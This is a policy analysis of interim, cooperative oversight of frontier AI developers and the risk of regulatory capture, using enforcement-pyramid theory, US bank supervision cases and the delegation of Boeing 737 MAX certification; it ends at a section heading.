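# Cooperative Regulation and the Risk of Capture in the Interim Oversight of Frontier AI Developers

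## What cooperative regulation and capture are, and why frontier AI raises the question

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Governments and outside experts have begun to check what these companies build, mostly without laws that require the companies to allow it. A government institute tests a new model because the developer agrees to provide it, and a developer follows a safety policy because it has publicly said it will. Interim oversight is oversight of this kind, which takes place before binding rules exist or before regulators can enforce them.

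Such oversight will almost certainly be cooperative. Cooperative regulation relies first on dialogue, shared information and negotiated fixes, and on penalties only if these fail. Inspectors of mines and nursing homes have long worked this way, as have bank examiners, some of whom work inside the banks. A familiar danger of this approach is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its overseer away from the public interest and towards its own. An overseer has to be close to a company to understand what it is doing, but closeness also makes capture easier. Whether interim oversight of AI can work depends largely on how far safeguards can prevent capture without limiting the overseer's understanding of the company.

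### Why oversight of AI started before the rules

Legislatures take years to write a statute, while the abilities of the leading AI models change within months. Regulators faced this problem before AI. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book that shaped much later thinking on cooperative regulation, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion in industries where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control and accountability in frontier AI, goes further, arguing that the older models of oversight suit slower technologies that stay inside one country and carry risks that people can describe in advance and mostly undo. National bank supervisors have limited authority beyond their borders, and a product recall can't retrieve a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make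 up the model) once they have spread beyond the company's control.

Knowledge matters as much as speed, because developers know how they trained their models and what went wrong in testing, while outsiders know mostly what the developers tell them. The think tank R Street, which prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, observes that lawmakers must therefore rely on industry expertise when they write the rules. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) calls for more regulatory capacity so that officials can follow the technology themselves, and warns that they will need even more if the number of developers grows.

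*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because only a few firms build frontier models, the law can follow their work without a massive near-term increase in state capacity. This holds for knowing whom to watch, but less clearly for knowing what they are doing. As Pranav Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and purely internal tools remain largely outside any formal regime. An overseer who wants to see those models therefore needs the company's permission.

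A contract binds only those who sign it, as *Who Can Say No?* notes, and it is weakest when the stakes are highest, because a laboratory that faces a stop to years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work to another jurisdiction. Mehta raises a different weakness, that an overseer can discover a risk without being able to act on it. In the United States, neither the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, nor CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, has a mandate to require reports of AI incidents or to enforce anything in response. For such incidents, both lack a backstop, a legal power that an overseer can use when cooperation fails.

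### Persuasion and the enforcement pyramid

When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote their book, regulators and academics disagreed about whether businesses obey the law only under threat or can be persuaded to. Ayres and Braithwaite thought both sides had too simple a view of people. Braithwaite had interviewed and observed managers in coal mining, drug companies and nursing homes, and had found that the same manager could be a hard-headed profit-seeker one month and a conscientious citizen the next. Regulators who only punish will insult the conscientious, provoke organised resistance and spend their budget in court. Punishment also leads firms to look for loopholes, which the state then writes ever narrower rules to close. Any firm that is out for money can exploit regulators who only persuade.

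The book cites a rough estimate from Chester Bowles, a wartime official at the US Office of Price Administration. He reckoned that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the remaining 75% would obey as long as the threat to the evaders was credible. These figures are his impression, not measurements, but they illustrate why punishing a few firms can protect the cooperation of many.

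The political scientist John Scholz had already modeled the problem as a game, which Ayres and Braithwaite adopted. In his hypothetical example, a factory emits sulphur. The firm either complies in good faith or evades the rules, and the agency either enforces them flexibly or insists on the letter. Each cell below shows the yearly cut in pollution and cost to the firm.

| | Agency enforces flexibly | Agency insists on the letter |
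|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

Each side gains in the short run by being uncooperative, whatever the other does. But if both are uncooperative, the air is dirtier and the firm is poorer than if both had cooperated. When the two deal with each other repeatedly, the agency can play tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates until the firm cheats, punishes it in the next round, and forgives it once it complies again. Cheating then saves the firm $1 million in one round and costs it an extra $2 million in the next, when it has to comply under strict enforcement to regain the agency's trust. On these figures, cooperation pays if the firm values a dollar in the next round at 50 cents or more today. This incentive only works if the firm expects to deal with the agency again.

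A regulator using tit-for-tat needs a way to punish firms that do not cooperate. The enforcement pyramid is a graded series of responses that starts with persuasion and rises to severe penalties if a firm does not cooperate. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, the agency first talks to the firm and then sends a warning letter. The next steps are civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its permanent loss. Most cases are handled at the persuasion stage. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that this is possible only because the agency can impose the severe penalties, since a manager who knows how far the agency can go has a reason to settle early.

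Intermediate penalties matter too. An agency whose only serious penalty is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever use it, because the public would find it absurd for an ordinary offence, and the station knows this. Graded penalties also discourage delay. When compliance is negotiable, a firm can gain by stalling even if compliance would cost little, unless each refusal brings a heavier response. A company racing to release its next model can gain a great deal by stalling.

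The evidence that strong powers make persuasion work is suggestive, but the theory still needs testing. Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite surveyed 96 Australian regulators and found a cluster of agencies that held enormous powers and almost never used them. The Reserve Bank, for instance, could take over a bank. Ayres and Braithwaite call them "benign big guns", but admit that the survey could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals any better than the others. Braithwaite (2005) later added that strong enforcement powers are expensive. He had developing countries in mind, but any newly founded regulator faces the same expense.

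Ayres and Braithwaite also draw a pyramid for whole industries. At the base, the industry regulates itself. The next level is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state ratifies them, then enforces them if the firm fails to. Direct government rules with penalties come above that. Several AI developers have published safety policies that set their own thresholds for stronger safeguards. By themselves, these policies fulfill the firm's role in enforced self-regulation but don't provide state ratification or enforcement.

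### How closeness leads to capture

The Australian survey also found that regulators tended to cooperate, and to avoid prosecution, where they oversaw few companies in a single industry, where the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and where many inspectors had come from the industry. These conditions help trust to grow, but as Ayres and Braithwaite recognise, they also make capture and even bribery easier, because people who meet often can gradually learn how much the other will concede. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well, with its handful of firms and its small pool of specialists who could work for either the firms or the regulator. The usual precautions against capture are to rotate staff, narrow officials' discretion and give one agency several industries to oversee, but each sacrifices some cooperation.

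In their model, capture is a change in what the overseer cares about. The overseer gives weight α to the firm's interest and 1 − α to the public's, so it is independent at α = 0 and wants whatever the firm wants at α = 1. Above some value in between, it prefers to leave a cheating firm unpunished, and tit-for-tat no longer works. In the sulphur game, with both sides' payoffs on a common scale, that value is 1/3. An overseer can therefore stop enforcing while it still cares twice as much about the public as about the firm.

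Ayres and Braithwaite think some sympathy for the firm benefits society. A regulator who cares somewhat about costs will not insist on expensive equipment after the firm has cut its emissions by a cheaper method. Sympathy becomes harmful when it extends to firms that cheat.

Capture became famous in a different form. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation, and that the regulation works primarily for the industry's benefit. An industry may want subsidies from the state, but it may prefer barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, he noted, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. ProMarket (2021) summarises why he expected producers to win such contests: they are few, well informed and organised, and consumers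 are none of these things. (Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.)

R Street applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that large developers may welcome strict safety laws because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply, and that sincere safety advocates give the large developers political cover. The argument deserves attention wherever legislatures write such laws, but interim oversight has few binding rules that a company could use against its rivals. The more likely danger is what Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call corrosive capture, in which firms weaken rules or their enforcement to avoid the cost. R Street's own remedy, competition among private overseers, might not prevent this, since a developer that pays for its oversight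 can choose a lenient provider.

Corrosive capture can happen without a bribe, for example through control of information. An overseer that knows only what the developer shows it will tend to examine what the developer thought worth examining, and if access is voluntary, asking an awkward question may put the next visit at risk. Fear can have a similar effect. Carpenter and Moss describe models in which officials would like to serve the public but firms deter them by threatening political or legal retaliation.

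A shared outlook is harder to detect. James Kwak, a contributor to the same book, calls it cultural capture. Through repeated contact, officials adopt the industry's assumptions and vocabulary until they struggle to imagine another approach, and they may not notice the change in themselves. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, predicted something similar in 1892 when he advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He reasoned that as the commission aged, it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things".

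Staff also move between an overseer and the firms it oversees, a pattern known as the revolving door. Former industry staff bring knowledge that the overseer badly needs, but they may also bring old loyalties. An official who hopes for a job at a company has a reason not to antagonise it. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later for a vice-presidency at a regulated company. They say only that capture is plausible in such a case.

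### A third party at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism as a solution to capture. It gives a public-interest group access to everything the regulator knows, a place in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the power to sue or prosecute if the regulator will not. Their simplest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the meeting at the end of the visit and receives the report. If the inspector lets a dangerous machine run, the representative can pursue the matter alone. Most Australian states had recently moved in this direction when Ayres and Braithwaite wrote.

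A company could also capture the public-interest group. The authors reply that the group's position should be open to challenge, with rival groups competing for the seat and members who have access to the same files able to vote out a leader who has become too lenient with the company. Braithwaite writes in *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt the regulator.

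*Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that the book underrates the subtle and varied influence of interest groups, so its reforms are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. The book concedes that its case for tripartism is purely theoretical. Frontier AI adds a practical difficulty, because the regulator's file may describe dangerous capabilities or weak points in a company's security, and few people would want every member of a campaign group to read it. A workable form of tripartism for AI would probably have to give full access to only a small group of vetted outsiders, which would make that group less open to challenge.

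### What would show that capture has happened

Accusations of capture often rest on thin evidence, which Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call an open secret in the field. They wrote after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when commentators blamed capture for both, and they complained that few had looked closely at the evidence. They remark that someone who quarrelled with a murder victim days before the death is a reasonable suspect, but that the quarrel alone would not convict him. Writers have likewise quoted Olney's letter for decades as proof that the railways captured the Commission, though it records only what one interested lawyer expected to happen.

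Their own definition is strict. Regulatory capture occurs when the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Carpenter and Moss draw from it a test for anyone who alleges capture:

- The claim must include an account of what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for someone to show that the account is wrong.
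- It must show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- It must show that the industry sought the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that a firm benefited from a decision does not meet this standard, because the regulator may have made a mistake or may have been right. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest of all American cases, but even that case does not clearly meet it, because the airlines' own part is still hard to prove.

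They admit that such a high bar may cause investigators to miss real cases. It is especially ill-suited to cultural capture. If officials come to share a company's outlook simply because they work beside its engineers, this does not count as capture because nobody intended it, although the public may be just as exposed. Presuming capture whenever an agency regularly adopts what the industry proposes would catch these cases, but it would also condemn regulators who adopted the proposals because the industry had the better argument. For AI, where the record is short and much of it is confidential, it seems wiser to keep the strict test and to speak of a risk of capture where the evidence falls short.

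Capture can also be weak or strong. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new arrangement. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common. An evaluator who is somewhat too friendly with a developer may still find dangers that nobody else outside the company would have found, so evidence of undue influence is not by itself a reason to end the arrangement.

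### An illustration with invented figures

A small calculation shows how access, capture and penalties work on one another. Suppose that a developer can save an amount c by cutting a safeguard. Let p be the chance that the overseer detects the cut, and a the chance that the overseer acts on what it finds. If it acts, the firm loses R in reputation, V in the value of continued cooperation, and F in fines. A firm that cares only about money will keep the safeguard if

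p × a × (R + V + F) ≥ c

Let c be 100 and R be 50, in millions of dollars. Cooperation with the overseer is worth 20 a year to the firm. The firm's discount factor is 0.9, so it values a benefit one year away at nine-tenths of what it would be worth today. The discounted value of all future cooperation is V = 20 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 180. At first the overseer cannot fine the firm, so F = 0.

| Situation | p | a | F | Expected loss | Firm's choice |
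|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 46 | Cuts the safeguard |
| Closer access | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 115 | Keeps it |
| Closer access, with capture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 57.5 | Cuts it |
| The same, with a fine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 600 | 207.5 | Keeps it |

With closer access, the firm complies even without a fine (F = 0), but only while the overseer acts on at least 87 per cent of what it finds. With a fine of 600 in reserve, the overseer could let three findings in four pass and the firm would still comply. A backstop therefore protects against a good deal of capture, but not against an overseer who never acts (a = 0), because the size of the fine then makes no difference.

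The value of cooperation also depends heavily on how much the firm values the future. If the discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.8, V falls from 180 to 80, the expected loss under closer access and a fully independent overseer falls from 115 to 65, and the firm cuts the safeguard. A developer may well discount the future that steeply if it believes the next year or two will settle who leads the industry. Publicity helps, but on these figures it would not be enough by itself to stop the firm from cutting the safeguard. If the public heard of every breach the overseer detected, whether or not the overseer acted, the expected loss in the captured case would rise only from 57.5 to 70.

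The formula makes three important simplifications. It treats p and a as separate, although the closeness that raises p may lower a. It assumes that the overseer would be as ready to impose a fine of 600 as to send a letter, though the television station example gives reason to doubt this. It also leaves out conscience, which Ayres and Braithwaite found to be a real motive among managers, including some who expected no penalty.

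### Four questions for any overseer

Banks, aircraft makers and AI developers have very different overseers, but the same four questions apply to each.

The chance of detection depends largely on what the overseer can see, and access varies enormously. Mehta proposes a scale on which an hour of testing with full access to a model's internals counts five times as much as an hour through the public interface. The ratio is a placeholder, not a measurement, but it illustrates how little one may learn from a count of testing hours alone.

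Some overseers can only send the company comments, while others can delay a product, impose a fine or withdraw a licence. It matters whether overseers with these powers have ever used them.

Money and careers are two of the ways an overseer can be captured, so it matters whether the firm pays the overseer's fee, whether the firm can end the arrangement, and where the overseer's staff worked before and hope to work next.

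A breach damages a company's reputation only if the public learns of it. Outsiders also need a record of what the overseer found and what it did next, because without one they can neither prove capture nor rule it out.

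## Bank examiners who work inside the banks

Government examiners monitor the largest American banks year-round, and some have desks inside them. This kind of continuing oversight is called supervision, and the officials who do it have the power to obtain information from a firm and wide discretion over how to respond. Bank supervisors have legal powers that most overseers of AI lack, so their record shows how working closely with a firm affects overseers even when they can fall back on those powers.

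### How resident supervision works

Several agencies supervise American banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, along with some state-chartered banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and, along with state regulators, examines most other state-chartered banks. According to Michael Bennett, who has studied bank supervision as a model for overseeing AI, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014. OCC examiners often work permanently in a bank's offices, while British supervisors usually do not.

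A team follows its bank through daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. It meets managers regularly, up to board level, and may ask how an executive became comfortable with a particular decision. It occasionally examines one subject in depth. The bank must by law provide the information the examiners ask for, but the examiners still depend on its staff to select and summarise it, because twenty people cannot read everything a large bank produces.

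Examiners sum up a bank's condition in a CAMELS rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 5. The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A worse rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums. The agencies keep ratings confidential because news of a poor one could start a run on the bank.

When examiners find a weakness, they usually record it as a "matter requiring attention", a private finding that the bank must correct. If the bank does not, the agency can move up an enforcement pyramid, first negotiating an informal agreement, which also stays private, and then issuing a formal order, which is normally public. It can fine the bank or remove its managers, and in the worst cases the bank can lose its charter or its deposit insurance. Supervised financial firms commonly pay for their supervision through fees, but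 a bank cannot end its supervision by refusing to pay.

### The Beim report and the Segarra recordings

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wanted to know why his examiners had missed the dangers behind the financial crisis. He gave David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, unrestricted access to the staff, on the understanding that the results would stay secret. Beim (2014) testified to the Senate that his earlier study of the New York Fed had significantly affected how it conducted examinations.

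Beim's 2009 report described examiners who were afraid to contradict their superiors, and managers who weakened findings until everyone could agree on them. Some of the people he interviewed thought that supervisors had shown the banks "excessive deference". One supervisor described seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Senior officials asked Beim to delete the remark, and he refused. Staff had noticed risk building up before the crisis and had given long presentations about it, but Beim found that none of the presentations ended with a decision to act.

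Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire independent-minded specialists and assess staff partly on their willingness to contradict their managers. Dudley thanked him. Beim told the news organisation ProPublica that Dudley never contacted him about the report again. The public can read the report only because a commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis released it in 2011, among hundreds of other documents.

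The New York Fed began to hire specialists, and in October 2011 it placed one of them, a lawyer named Carmen Segarra, at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before her managers dismissed her seven months later. In 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts from the recordings.

Many of the recordings concern a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. Santander paid Goldman about $40 million to take shares in its Brazilian subsidiary and return them a few years later, which reduced the capital that Santander had to hold. Michael Silva, who led the examiners at Goldman, thought the deal "legal but shady". The New York Fed's general counsel cautioned him against asserting powers that the Fed did not have. Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to obtain a statement of no objection from the New York Fed,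 and Silva said he had never given one. A Goldman executive replied that the clause existed only for the firm's own benefit, and the examiners moved on. One of them later worried that pressing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. The team discussed sending a non-binding letter of concern, but it is unclear whether they sent it.

The general counsel may have been right about the law, so his caution is poor evidence of capture. The worry about future disclosure is harder to excuse, because Goldman had a legal duty to answer the examiners' questions. If officials who can require answers treat information as a favour, evaluators who need a company's consent for access have a much stronger reason to do so.

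Segarra lost her job over a second dispute. After a long examination, she concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met Federal Reserve guidance. A Goldman executive had told examiners that there was "no one policy per se". Silva pointed to a passage on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct and, in one recorded meeting, repeatedly urged her to change her finding. She refused, but said she would accept being overruled after she submitted it. He dismissed her a week later.

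The New York Fed denied retaliating and said it had dismissed her for her performance. Some colleagues had found her abrasive. A judge threw out her lawsuit without ruling on its merits. Goldman maintained that she was wrong about its policies. Two compliance experts who had worked as examiners read the code for ProPublica, and both thought it fell short of the guidance.

One examiner's recordings at one bank cannot show how common such behaviour was. They also do not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because they contain no sign that Goldman sought her dismissal or directed her managers' decision. But they show much of the deference Beim had described, and they were made almost three years after his report, in the middle of a reorganisation meant to make supervision more forceful.

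### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 gave the public an unusually detailed view of confidential supervision. The following month, the Federal Reserve (2023) published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, led by Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision. Barr put much of the blame on the bank's managers and directors, who had failed to control basic interest-rate and liquidity risks, but he also wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

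Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. The Federal Reserve concluded that when they did identify weaknesses, they did too little to make the bank correct them. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Staff had spent months preparing an informal agreement on its risk management, but the bank collapsed before they delivered it.

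Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could impose severe penalties as a last resort, but their findings remained unresolved. The threat of such penalties probably means little to a bank that expects its examiners to be slow to escalate.

Barr partly blamed a change in supervisory policy, which had lowered standards and encouraged a less assertive approach. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a commentary by bankregblog, calls these conclusions the most interesting in the review, and also "the most nebulous". A change of tone among senior officials is hard to document, and it would be harder still to prove that the industry caused it. The Federal Reserve was also reviewing itself, which limits how far its account of its own motives can be trusted.

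US policy has since moved towards narrower supervision. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to issue "matters requiring attention" only for breaches of banking law and for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The next month the Federal Reserve instructed examiners, in published principles, to concentrate on material financial risks rather than on procedures and documentation. Supporters say that long lists of minor findings distract attention from the risks that cause banks to fail. The 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank could equally support this argument or the case for tougher enforcement. Mehta notes a similar swing in the rules for designating financial firms as systemically important. Federal officials tightened those rules in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of that change in 2026.

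### State and federal examiners at the same banks

American banks can choose between a state and a national charter, and a risky bank may pick the more lenient regulator, so comparing one regulator's banks with another's would be misleading. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using a 1994 law under which state and federal examiners alternate at many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed, so neither agency is more likely to arrive when the bank is in trouble. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample in their working paper covered state banks with assets below $10 billion and ratings of 3 or better, from 1996 to 2010.

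Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly offset these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest for the management component of the rating, which depends most on the examiner's judgement. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits, which suggests that they were correcting problems the examiners had raised. Some banks put their accounts in order shortly before a federal examination, so the true difference in strictness may be larger than the measured one.

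Leniency appears to have had harmful effects. States whose examiners were more lenient, relative to federal ones, had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay the government aid they had received during the financial crisis. Banks that state and federal examiners rated very differently were also more likely to fail later. These results are less certain than the comparison of ratings, because lenient states may differ from strict ones in other ways. The published version claims only that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective.

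In their 2012 working paper, Agarwal and colleagues thought that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. Their 2013 version reports no support for corruption, including the revolving door, as an explanation. Local unemployment best explained the leniency of state examiners, who seem to have worried that a crackdown would hurt the local economy. Shortages of money and skilled staff also mattered. Two of the working paper's four authors worked at Federal Reserve banks when CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, commented on it, so they had some institutional interest in the comparison. Still, the fixed rotation makes the main result difficult to dismiss.

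An examiner who is lenient with a bank to protect local jobs can do as much harm as one who hopes to work there, and a rule about future employment would not change the first examiner's behaviour. Governments that count on AI companies for economic growth could become lenient for a similar reason, even if the companies do nothing to encourage it.

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used data on how Federal Reserve supervisors spend their time to study whether the amount of supervision matters. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest firms in each Federal Reserve district, so a firm near the top of one district receives more attention than a similar firm in a district with larger firms. The researchers matched such firms and compared them. The more closely supervised firms held less risky loans and were less volatile,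 but did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

This evidence for close supervision is encouraging, but it concerns the hours that supervisors spend on a firm. Neither study isolates the effect of basing examiners inside the bank.

### Safeguards and their effects

The most familiar safeguard is rotation. The New York Fed tries to move its examiners to another bank every few years, before courtesy towards people they see daily turns into loyalty. With each move, the examination team loses some knowledge of how that bank works. Rotation also doesn't change an agency's culture. The examiners Beim interviewed were afraid of their superiors, and an examiner reassigned to another bank still works for the same agency.

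US law also imposes a one-year cooling-off period, during which a senior examiner who has left the agency cannot take a job at a bank they recently supervised. If Agarwal and colleagues are right about why state examiners were lenient, such rules address a fairly small part of the problem. But they studied smaller banks, and a job at Goldman Sachs may tempt an examiner more than one at a local lender.

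In a horizontal review, examiners look at the same subject at several banks and compare the results. Segarra took part in a similar exercise in April 2012, when compliance specialists stationed at different banks met to discuss their conclusions. Those stationed at other banks agreed that Goldman's conflict-of-interest policies fell short. The meeting provided an independent check on her judgement, but the managers responsible for Goldman did not have to accept its conclusions.

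A second agency can also watch the same bank. Before the rotation law, state and federal examiners both oversaw a bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient once the two agencies took turns. Two overseers seem to help when they oversee a bank together, but if they alternate, the more lenient one can undo the stricter one's work.

Outside review has a mixed record. Beim could ask anyone anything, and secrecy helped him get frank answers, but it also kept outsiders from asking what the New York Fed had done about his report. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the OCC could do more to address the risk of capture. The evidence on how agencies differ is much better than the evidence on whether rotating examiners or delaying their next job makes them stricter.

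### The proposal to supervise AI developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should oversee these companies much as they oversee banks. Many of the gravest risks from AI remain speculative, so he proposes that officials learn about the companies first and intervene when they find a reason to.

A statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings. They would also learn about models that a company uses internally and has not announced. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to the others. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a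 licence.

In the longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, where the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could succeed. He believes frontier AI meets all three conditions. The bank cases cast most doubt on whether it meets the last one, because Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had extensive access and strong powers and still did not get its problems fixed in time.

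He acknowledges the danger of capture, especially since AI companies can pay far more than governments. Supervisors might also act arbitrarily, and their access to company secrets would make them a target for hackers. He still thinks the case for supervision outweighs these drawbacks. He would rely on the appeal of public service and real decision-making power to recruit experts. He proposes safeguards including a cooling-off period of several years, peer review of supervisors by other organisations and an official devil's advocate. Segarra's experience suggests that the devil's advocate would need protection from dismissal, since an agency can hire people to disagree and then refuse to tolerate it.

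Bennett builds on Wills's argument with a proposal for "dedicated continuous supervision", in which a permanent team watches each developer. He argues that a company can prepare for a scheduled test but has more trouble gaming a supervisor who may ask for anything. Danger may also arise between releases, when a developer uses its newest model for its own research. Such teams are expensive, but he counts only three to six American companies at the frontier. He thinks supervisors could do most of the work remotely, without permanent desks at the companies, and visit when they need to examine a model's internals, so that no copy of its weights leaves the building. Bennett concedes that supervision makes capture more likely than standardised regulation does, because officials have so much discretion and exercise it largely in secret. Anthropic has since drawn on the banking comparison for embedded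 evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with continuing access close to an employee's.

Finance also offers a model that puts more distance between the companies and the state. Mark Thomas (2026) proposes an industry body under federal supervision, similar to FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Google adopted the structure in its policy framework of June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded version in July. Industry money might let such a body hire experts quickly, but the government would have to guard against companies capturing the body as well as the government's own officials.

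### Where the comparison with banks fails

A bank needs a charter to operate and must admit its examiners. An AI developer in the United States needs no comparable licence. Wills's ban would impose a similar duty on developers, but only once a legislature passed it. Until then, a government could assign a team to each developer and hold regular meetings, as bank supervisors do, but the developer would be free to end the meetings.

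Bank examiners can also rely on numbers with an agreed meaning. Regulators set a minimum for a bank's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) as a share of its risk-weighted assets, and a bank that falls below it has little room to argue. No comparable measure exists for the safety of an AI model. Bennett thinks this lack of a measure strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. It may also make that supervision less reliable. Agarwal and colleagues found that examiners disagreed most where they relied most on judgement, and an AI supervisor would for now rely on judgement for almost everything.

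Mehta has tried to construct an equivalent of risk-weighted assets, which he calls effective compute-at-risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train a model. A measures how autonomously the model can act, and R measures its reach, or how widely people and other systems use it. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the highest level in the industry. A model with half the maximum autonomy and a fifth of the maximum reach would score a tenth of its training compute. A higher score would require stronger safeguards, such as tighter isolation or more independent audits. The formula gives a powerful model a score near zero while it remains sealed off, even though a company can quickly connect it to other systems, so Mehta sets a minimum value for R. He points out that banks' risk weights are also estimates and have still proved useful. But nobody has yet calibrated his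 measure on real systems, and a developer could dispute each factor. Better numbers would not ensure enforcement either, since Silicon Valley Bank failed over interest-rate and liquidity risks that banks routinely measure.

Finally, bank examiners have many banks to compare. At the time of the working paper on state and federal examiners, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve together examined about 5,000 state-chartered banks. Comparing many banks helps supervisors learn what is normal, and Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings stood out because supervisors could compare it with its peers. There are only a handful of frontier developers. A horizontal review can show that one of them is less careful than the rest, but if they all neglect the same precaution, the review may make the neglect look like standard practice.

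## Aircraft certification delegated to Boeing's own staff

In American aviation, engineers on a manufacturer's payroll do much of the regulator's work, whereas bank examiners may grow close to the banks they watch but are employed by the government. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), still has strong legal powers. It must certify an aircraft before the manufacturer may sell it for use in the United States, and it can ground a model that is already flying. Boeing's 737 MAX is therefore a test of whether people paid by a firm can do an overseer's work even when the overseer has full legal powers. The same question applies to internal control teams at AI companies and to outside auditors paid by those companies.

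Much of the evidence comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report's account of the certification rests largely on Boeing's internal documents and on official reviews, including one by the Transportation Department's inspector general and a joint review that the FAA commissioned from aviation authorities.

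### How delegation works

The FAA has relied on private individuals to make certification findings for more than 50 years. It has too few staff to check every part of an aircraft, and a manufacturer's engineers know the product in more detail. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for similar reasons.

Under the older American system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act on its behalf. Some of them worked for manufacturers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gives this authority to a company, and the company sets up a unit of its own employees to exercise it. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 authorised representatives, whom Boeing appointed, paid and supervised.

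Certification under ODA works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer plans how it will show that the aircraft meets FAA rules.
2. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate. It should keep those that concern new or safety-critical features.
3. For the delegated items, authorised representatives use tests and inspections to decide whether the design complies.
4. The FAA reviews their work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues a type certificate that approves the design.
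5. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can also allow the manufacturer to issue.

In 2018 four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for roughly every 60 Boeing representatives. Only six of those engineers were senior.

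### How the MAX software passed through the system

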